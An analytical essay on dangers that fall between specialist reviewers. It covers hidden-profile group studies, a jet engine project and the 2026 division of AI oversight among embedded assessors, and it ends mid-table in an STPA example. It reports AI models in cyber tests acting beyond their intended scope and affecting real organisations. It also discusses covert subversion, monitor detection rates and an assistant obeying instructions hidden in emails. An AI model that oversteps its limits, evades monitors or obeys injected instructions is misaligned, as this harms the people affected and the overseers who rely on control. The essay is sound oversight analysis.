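Anthropic had a similar episode in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company found three faults in the systems that run its models. A routing error affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted some output. A fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude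 on three types of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them, so again no single cause was evident from the reports.

These were separate component failures that happened to coincide. They reached outside developers using the API, whereas the 2026 changes affected only Claude Code and two related products. The company's tests missed the problems both times. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can keep a fault from showing up in test scores. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. Those rules protect users and are worth some delay in finding faults, but they make it more important that users can report problems.

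After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and use them in more places. About six months later, its tests again failed to reproduce the problems customers were describing. In its 2026 postmortem, the company said users had made it possible to find and fix the faults by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

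## Studies of groups whose members each hold part of the evidence

Anthropic's automated reviewer found the Claude Code fault once a single model could read the code on both sides of the interface. Most organisations assign each side to a different specialist and rely on a meeting to combine their knowledge. Psychologists have studied such meetings since the 1980s using a puzzle called a hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows the facts that favour a wrong option, but each person knows only a few of the facts that favour the right one. The group could identify the right option by sharing what its members know, but most groups fail to do so.

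### A hidden profile at a release meeting

Suppose three reviewers meet to decide whether a company should release a new version of an assistant that answers customers' emails. All three know that it passed the standard safety tests, makes fewer mistakes than the old version and pleased customers in a trial. Each also knows one thing the others do not.

| Reviewer | What only this reviewer knows | Why it seems acceptable |
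|---|---|---|
| Security | The assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in an incoming email | The reviewer thinks staff check every reply |
| Privacy | The assistant can now look up any customer's records | The reviewer thinks it takes orders only from staff |
| Operations | The assistant now sends replies without a check by staff | The reviewer thinks each reply draws only on the sender's own records |

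Each of the three reviewers has three reasons to release the assistant and one small reservation. Each is right about their own subject but wrong about another reviewer's. If they begin by comparing conclusions, they will agree within a minute to release it. Comparing facts would show them that a stranger could email the assistant an instruction to send back another customer's records, and that nobody would stop it.

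### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, a study of students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student president. Based on other students' ratings, candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

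In some groups, every student read the full descriptions. In others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Where the experimenters wanted B to look best, each student also read all of B's good points and only one of B's bad ones. Together, the four students still had every fact. The experimenters warned everyone that others in their group might have different information, then took the descriptions away before the discussion began.

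Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A, the right answer. Of the 38 groups with divided facts, only 18 per cent did, which is worse than picking a name at random. Where the facts students received favoured B, 25 per cent of students preferred A before the discussion and 20 per cent afterwards. After the discussion, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. The seven divided groups that chose A all happened to include at least two people who had favoured A before the discussion.

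Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they steered two students towards B and two towards C. Those groups chose A 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the groups steered towards B alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

One weakness of the experiment is that the "right" candidate was partly a matter of taste. A third of the students who had read everything initially preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes largely avoided this problem by giving each characteristic a score and paying people to find the best candidate, and their groups also did worse than guessing.

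### What 65 studies found

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research. Groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had everything, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two further results from the same analysis. The more of its members' unique facts a group brought up, the better it tended to decide (a correlation of 0.56). The share of the discussion that it spent on those facts mattered less (0.25). Squaring the correlations gives the proportion of the variation in decision quality that goes with each measure:

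0.56² ≈ 0.31 and 0.25² ≈ 0.06

Mentioning each fact once seems more important than dwelling on it. Correlations cannot show that sharing information causes good decisions, since an able group may both share more and decide better. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found much the same in groups of three, where the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information people discussed.

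Longer meetings may not bring out what only one member knows. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and confirmed that teams that share information perform better. According to The Psychologist, they also found that groups that talked more tended to share less of the information held by only one member.

### Why people leave facts out

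Some of the trouble is arithmetic. If each of three reviewers has a probability p of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others, then

chance that a fact known to all three comes up = 1 − (1 − p)³

chance that a fact known to one person comes up = p

chance that all three unique facts come up = p³

At p = 0.5, these are 88, 50 and 13 per cent. Even conscientious reviewers who mention 80 per cent of what they know would mention all three unique facts only 51 per cent of the time. Leaving facts out matters more for interaction hazards than for student elections. Each good point about candidate A helped a little by itself, so hearing half of them was useful, but at the release meeting the danger still looks contained to anyone who hears only two of the three facts.

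People also arrive with opinions, remember the facts that support them and feel they ought to argue for them. They then judge new facts by whether they fit those opinions. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would still fail even if members shared every fact, because people would undervalue the facts that went against their first choice. Hearing other people's opinions early makes this worse. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), 61 per cent of participants solved the puzzle when they did not know what their colleagues preferred, compared with 28 per cent when they did.

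People also like being agreed with. In another study that Nicholson and colleagues describe, people rated a partner as more competent if the partner mentioned facts that supported the rater's view. In their own recordings, Nicholson and colleagues looked for moments when someone pretended to recognise a fact that only another group member had, apparently for fear of seeming ill-informed. A specialist who nods at another specialist's unfamiliar jargon does the same thing.

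### Remedies tested on people

The simplest successful remedy is to exchange facts before opinions. When Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told face-to-face groups to do this, 40 per cent solved the puzzle, compared with 7 per cent of groups that began by stating their preferences. Nicholson and colleagues list other methods that improved decisions: making it clear who knows what, requiring the group to rank every option, and including someone who sincerely disagrees. Training people to be vigilant about information brought more facts into the discussion but did not reliably improve the choice. Making a group answerable to an outside audience improved neither the sharing of facts nor the choice, which suggests that a regulator's scrutiny may not lead a committee to pool its evidence.

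*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue the opposite case, made better decisions than groups left to talk freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Familiarity among members may make disagreement easier. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports that in a murder-mystery task, groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups that included people who knew each other did best when the clues were divided.

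Nicholson and colleagues tested a popular exercise in which a group imagines that its decision has gone badly and explains why. In their first experiment, 31 of 56 groups initially chose the right candidate for a university post and 25 chose a wrong one. After the exercise, 11 of the 25 switched to the right candidate, but 18 of the 31 switched to a wrong one, so the number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. The researchers conclude from their two experiments together that the exercise helps. The first experiment suggests that it mainly makes groups change their minds, which is useful only if they were probably wrong to begin with.

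### Groups of language models

Companies increasingly divide work, including reviews, among several AI agents that talk to one another. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested how well such groups pool evidence, using HiddenBench, their benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose an evacuation route. One agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge, so this task is closer to an interaction hazard than the student election was.

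Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups whose agents each held some of the facts answered correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups. Models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better at pooling facts. Some versions of GPT-5, for example, did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

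People had the same weakness to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, the accuracy of human groups rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent afterwards, while people with all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts (73.3 per cent) but worse after a discussion (23.3 per cent).

Telling the GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their score to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. Scores rose with more rounds of discussion up to 15, then fell. Larger groups gained less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less than one, although the tasks also differed. A single contrarian agent doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

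Changing the procedure worked much better than changing the instructions, as a test on 18 of the tasks showed.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

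In the third procedure, each agent offers one or two relevant facts per round and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it sums up the best evidence and what remains uncertain. The gains look large partly because the starting scores are so low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 per cent on the full benchmark after ordinary discussion, so the procedure would probably add less elsewhere. But the last row suggests that these models' main problem was failing to disclose facts. People, by contrast, would often reject the right answer even when they had all the facts.

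Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, put a controller in charge of the discussion. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each answer. The controller uses these reports to track how uncertain and divided the group is, and checks whether the last message added anything new. It treats it as a particular warning sign when the group's average confidence in one answer passes 70 per cent early on without much fresh evidence. It then chooses whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for a clarification, ask for new evidence or bring in a quiet agent. Challenges and requests for clarification go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and requests for evidence go to the one that has spoken least.

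The controller also checks its choices by trying each possible move on a copy of the discussion and measuring how far its preferred move falls short of the best one. If the shortfall exceeds a threshold based on earlier discussions, it picks a better move. The method can guarantee that, say, 90 per cent of its preferred moves fall within the threshold, provided that new discussions resemble the earlier ones. But the guarantee concerns a score for the state of the discussion, and that score can improve while the group settles on a wrong answer. In tests on 12 models, the controller made groups more accurate than fixed turns or free discussion did. Some groups also beat agents that had all the evidence from the start, which suggests that a well-run discussion can help agents use facts as well as find them.

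### Who talked to whom on a jet engine

Engineers on a real project have years of experience, written requirements and months to talk. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) examines how the makers of the PW4098, a large Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine, used that time. The engine had 54 main components in eight systems, such as the fan and the low-pressure turbine. A separate team designed each component, and the company grouped the teams by system.

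The researchers first asked experienced engineers which components depended on which others. A dependency could be a matter of fit, or a transfer of force, material, energy or information, such as vibration passing from the turbine's fixed vanes to its rotating blades. The answers produced a grid with 569 interfaces. The researchers then asked the teams whom they had gone to for technical information during detailed design, and recorded 423 links in a second grid. Comparing the two grids showed which interfaces were matched by communication between teams.

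The team that depended on another component reported no direct exchange with the team designing it for 220 of the 569 interfaces, or 39 per cent. The share was 52 per cent for interfaces between teams in different system groups. Overall, engineers failed to discuss 28 per cent of strong interfaces and 47 per cent of weak ones. But the researchers found no sign that an interface's strength helped teams overcome the boundary between groups. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones.

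A missing conversation was not necessarily a mistake, because teams in the same group often got what they needed through a third team. Six integration teams, which the comparison left out, also talked to almost everyone. Most missed weak interfaces reduced performance or durability only slightly, but two missed strong ones caused major setbacks. One led to overloaded parts in early tests, which forced a redesign and the rebuilding of test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, which nobody discovered until the first engines were in service.

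Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this with a shared requirements document that teams updated regularly. In two cases, teams met the written requirements and saw no need to talk, so they missed further loads passing between their components that the document did not mention. The survey also found 74 links between teams whose components had no listed interface. In some of these cases, talking uncovered critical interfaces that the experts had missed.

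Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain why an experienced company can be especially prone to such gaps. They studied makers of the equipment that aligns patterns on semiconductor chips, where new products repeatedly changed how familiar components worked together. A company that has made one design for years organises its departments and habits of communication around that design. People learn whom to ask and which effects they can ignore, and eventually stop thinking about either. If the links between components change while the components stay much the same, each department still looks competent, and the company has trouble noticing that its knowledge of the whole is out of date.

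The PW4098, a derivative of an earlier engine, shows how interfaces can be neglected. Many of its components fit together exactly as before, as intended, but the heat and forces passing between them changed. After the study, Pratt & Whitney created teams for some of the neglected interfaces, including one for the loads that a broken fan blade would send through the engine.

### From puzzles to professional review

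Hidden-profile experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. Their designers choose facts that mislead everyone in the same direction, and nobody knows how often real decisions have that structure. Li and colleagues, for example, kept a computer-generated task only if GPT-4.1 nearly always failed it when given only partial information. The students in the 1985 experiment discussed the facts from memory, whereas reviewers can bring their files. Specialists also know that their colleagues have different expertise, and knowing who knows what helps groups.

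In other ways, professional review is harder than the experiments. Each fact in an experiment is one plain sentence that anyone can understand, so disclosing everything takes a minute. A security team may have thousands of findings, and a colleague from another field may not recognise the one that matters. The Army could have read out its altimeter tolerances at a meeting with the FAA without anyone thinking of the 75-foot gap above the helicopter route. In the experiments, everyone with a relevant fact is in the room and has no reason to hide it. At NASA, though, the warning about cold O-rings did not pass from one level of briefing to the next.

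The jet engine study is better evidence about professionals, although it covers one project at one company and relies on what teams remembered of their conversations. It is also more useful to a manager, because the engineers could list most of the interfaces in advance. A manager with such a list can ask the teams on either side of each interface what they assume about each other's work. At the invented release meeting, asking this would have exposed the danger even if no reviewer had thought their own fact worth mentioning.

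## How AI oversight was divided among specialists in 2026

Anyone who wants a list of the interfaces in AI oversight, like the one for the jet engine, has to piece it together from company policies, assessors' announcements and incident reports. These documents describe the separate checks in detail but contain much less about how they fit together.

### Thresholds, teams and institutes

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stronger precautions. Each threshold covers one type of danger. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals separately with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has one threshold for AI that automates AI research and another for new biological and chemical weapons. A separate part of the report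 assesses misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Companies also divide the work by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards that start with containing models during research, then add alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protections against misuse once the public can use it.

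Outside testers specialise too. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work, and cyberattacks. Governments run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, its researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so their evidence about GPT-5 was weaker.

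The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to a duty to assess risks in combination. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories define levels for each risk separately but must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. This is weaker than a duty to search for dangerous combinations, because a company could rate all four risks acceptable and conclude that the total is too, without asking whether one makes another worse.

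Suppose a model cannot design a biological weapon and is only a mediocre hacker. It falls below the thresholds for both biological and cyber risk, but it might still help someone steal confidential research and then explain it to them. The biology team would test what the model knows and the cyber team would test what it can break into, and both could correctly report that it had passed.

Assessing whole companies instead of single models is one existing practice that could catch hazards that fall between specialist reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how staff used and monitored AI. This resembles an integration review, although the companies approved which non-public information METR could publish.

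The other practice is the safety case, a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that a safety case gathers specific, testable claims and has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI expects several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, each suited to their expertise. It also wants outsiders to test an interface, namely how AI agents interact with access controls and containment. But the company writes the argument that joins the parts, and outsiders may see only the part they were asked to check.

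### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the terms as the parties first described them.

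| Assessor | Question | People, time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Interpretability researchers, using Goodfire's own software | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
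| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One public report, on released models only |

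Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit research lab does not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

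Critics objected most to the assessors' limited access to employees and their conversations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

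Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out plans for a pilot covering training, testing, internal use and the detectability of a model's reasoning. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The public cannot yet tell who is right, but Apollo's agreement lets it explain in its reports how any limits affected its conclusions.

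### Overlaps and omissions

The four assignments overlap considerably. Apollo, Goodfire and METR all planned to examine training, and Apollo and Transluce both planned to look at tests for bad behaviour. METR has also provisionally agreed to make a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which is close to Apollo's question about detectability. Some overlap is useful because two groups using different methods can check each other's work.

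All four deal with alignment and the safeguards around models during training and internal use. None was asked to examine biological or cyber misuse by the public, or the effects of ChatGPT on its users. OpenAI's own teams and other outside testers check some of these areas, but no embedded assessor is in a position to notice that, for example, a change made to improve alignment has weakened a safeguard against misuse.

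No published term makes anyone responsible for combining the four sets of findings. OpenAI's announcement has sections on scope, security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, but none on combining results. The most likely candidate is the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and can hear disputes about access. It may also receive the other assessors' full findings and read them together. OpenAI's researchers could also read all the findings together, but they would be judging their employer's work.

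Combining the findings matters because the strength of one can depend on another. Apollo planned to check whether models had attempted subversion, meaning covert attempts to defeat their developers' controls, during internal use. It also planned to check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Suppose a model has made 20 attempts, and the monitors have a probability d of catching each one, independently. Then:

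chance that the monitors catch none = (1 − d)²⁰

If d is 0.5, the chance that 20 attempts all go undetected is about one in a million, so a clean record is excellent evidence that the model did not make 20 attempts. If d is 0.1, the chance is 12 per cent, and if d is 0.01, it is 82 per cent, so a clean record is almost no evidence. The person who reads the logs needs a result from the person who tests the monitors to know which value applies. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a model that had found one way past a monitor could use it again. A clean record would therefore be weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

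Under its original plan, Apollo would have answered both questions itself. If its scope has shrunk as much as Meinke says, someone else will have to answer one or both, and someone will have to combine the answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given one assessor, METR, broader access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, the company announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

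METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report five days later, but did not use the new access to produce it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. It attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public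 evidence suggested.

In November, METR assessed the part of the report on automated AI research, this time with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected METR's findings.

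These two reviews are more worrying together than apart. In October, the main reassurance about misalignment was that the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. If AI is speeding up AI research, that could stop being true sooner than a reader of the misalignment review alone would expect. This is an inference from METR's two conclusions, and a single assessor with access to both subjects can make it easily. Two separate assessors could each have rated the risk "low" without seeing the connection.

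An earlier METR review shows why broader access is useful even within one subject. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had not had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

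### Who set the test conditions

Companies and outside testers also divide responsibility for the conditions of a test. To learn what a model can do, a tester may need a version without its usual cyber safeguards, which would block many of the tasks. The company provides the model, and the tester builds a simulated network for it to attack. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed that models in such tests had acted outside the simulations, in some cases affecting real people and organisations.

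UK AISI had connected its tests to the internet so that models could fetch tools, as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute had also turned off the cyber safeguards. Its instructions listed the networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the open internet. UK AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

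Live internet access made the test realistic, and removing the safeguards let it measure capability. The danger came from combining these conditions with unclear instructions and more capable models, which makes this a fairly good example of an interaction hazard. But the instructions were deficient on their own, and a careful reviewer could have questioned them without studying anything else.

The tests run by Irregular, a security company that works for OpenAI, failed in a simpler way, through a component failure. Irregular meant to isolate its tests from the internet but configured them wrongly, and the models were told they had no internet access. The division of work made the error more serious. Lowering a model's safeguards is much safer when the environment is sealed, so the company that supplies the model depends on a setting that the tester controls.

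Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests that one partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only because staff gathering transcripts for METR's outside review came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

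The UK AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI about the incident until 3 August. It may have needed the time to establish what had happened. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of tests, considers requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, stopping a test and reporting incidents. The length of that list suggests that OpenAI had been leaving many of these decisions to the tester or settling them case by case.

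### Redactions, conversations and three dismissals

The terms of embedded assessment control what information can leave the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

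Companies have legitimate reasons for such rules, since competitors could use details of training methods, attackers could use details of safeguards, and a remark in a corridor may be wrong. But people often learn of a danger that falls between departments through informal remarks. At Babcock and Wilcox, a conversation at the water cooler was the last chance to resolve a confusion about reactor cooling. Employees who are unsure whether a worry matters may well keep quiet if they have to notify the company before raising it.

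That concern became more pressing on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

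The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The evidence that would settle the matter is mostly confidential. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while raising a real safety concern. Whichever is closer to the truth, employees now have reason to be careful when they talk to outside evaluators. A list of approved contacts may help the people on it, because they know they are allowed to speak, but it does not help a colleague in another department who has the missing fact.

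### Arguments for and against dividing the work

Specialisation has clear benefits. METR's criticism of the staff survey came from people who had studied how badly such surveys can mislead. Testing biological risks requires biologists, who are not the experts needed to find signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Several assessors are also harder to influence than one, and a company would find it awkward to dismiss four unfavourable reports. Narrow assignments show who has failed to answer a question and limit how many outsiders know a company's most sensitive secrets.

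Those benefits depend on each assignment being broad enough to answer its question, and on the assessor being able to follow a problem beyond it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A specialist who receives only the model cannot assess those risks. Assessors are also less independent when the company under review sets the scope and approves the staff. OpenAI's assessors are at least not its own employees.

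A modest remedy would keep the specialists but make one person or group responsible for the connections between their areas, with the right to see all the findings and ask for further tests. Appointing one assessor for everything would not solve the problem, because nobody is expert in every subject, and even a test of a complete system can miss a harm it does not measure, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did in 2025. The evidence that this coordinating role is missing varies in strength.

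| Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessors have less access than employees | Documented in Transluce's terms and in Apollo's rules on talking to staff |
| OpenAI narrowed Apollo's assignment | Disputed: Apollo's head of research says so and OpenAI denies it |
| Companies and testers had not settled all the conditions of cyber tests | Documented by the incidents and by OpenAI's promised review, though the earlier agreements are not public |
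| Nobody is responsible for combining the four assessors' findings | Inferred from the published terms; a committee or internal team may be doing it |
| Dangers that span two risk thresholds escape review | Inferred from the separate thresholds; none of the incidents above is an example |

Some critics worry more about habit than about missing roles. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison predicted that AI coding agents were due for their own Challenger disaster, because people keep giving them broad access to their computers and feel safer each time nothing goes wrong. He was building on an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI.

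The testing incidents partly fit this argument. Internet access had become standard in UK AISI's cyber tests, and earlier tests without a known incident may have made it seem safer than it was for newer models. But the institute had openly chosen internet access to make the tests realistic, and stopped allowing it after the incidents, whereas NASA kept flying despite repeated O-ring damage.

The idea also assumes a standard from which people can drift. OpenAI says that no such standard exists for embedded assessment, so outsiders may find it hard to show that anything has gone wrong if access shrinks a little with each new agreement. Transluce intends to record its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare the access each company allows and see whether it changes from year to year.

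## Hazard analysis of a whole AI system

Anyone in charge of the connections between AI specialists would need a way to find the dangers there. One candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use widely in aviation, defence and car making. Nancy Leveson developed it to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. She thinks engineers can do more about complex systems than Perrow allowed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain how to use STPA in the *STPA Handbook*.

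### Accidents in which no part fails

Older methods look for something going wrong with a part or a process. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they ask what would happen if a condition such as flow or pressure differed from its intended value. A fault tree can combine several failures, such as the stuck relief valve and the closed backup valves at Three Mile Island, but someone must first recognise each event as a failure.

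Hazard analysis is hard when no component has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The software team had the program start early to spread the processor's workload, so it picked up a false signal and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

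Leveson (2026) describes a similar case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. A protection system had closed to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas. It worked as designed, but closing it also trapped gas in the reactor. The designers had relied on old tests showing that the catalyst would not react with the liquid used to warm it. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

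An aircraft's weight can be found by adding up the weights of its parts, but its safety can be checked part by part only if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and if the parts do not affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. Leveson's theory of accidents, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses those commands using a "process model", which is its representation of the state of the process. Accidents happen when this control does not keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can an inaccurate process model, missing feedback or conflicting commands from two controllers.

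### A release committee, step by step

To illustrate the four steps of STPA, suppose a company wants to update its public AI assistant with a new reward signal based on users' ratings and a feature that remembers past conversations. Each development team tests only its own change, and a release committee decides from the two reports whether to release the update. The example resembles the GPT-4o update of April 2025, except that OpenAI did test its changes together.

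The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Here the loss is that a user is seriously harmed after following the assistant's encouragement. The hazard is that the assistant encourages users to carry out harmful plans. The company cannot control a user's state of mind, but it can influence what the assistant says. The safety constraint reverses the hazard. The assistant must not encourage harmful plans, and if it does, the company must notice and stop it.

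In the second step, analysts draw who controls what and with what feedback. The table gives the same information as the drawing.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
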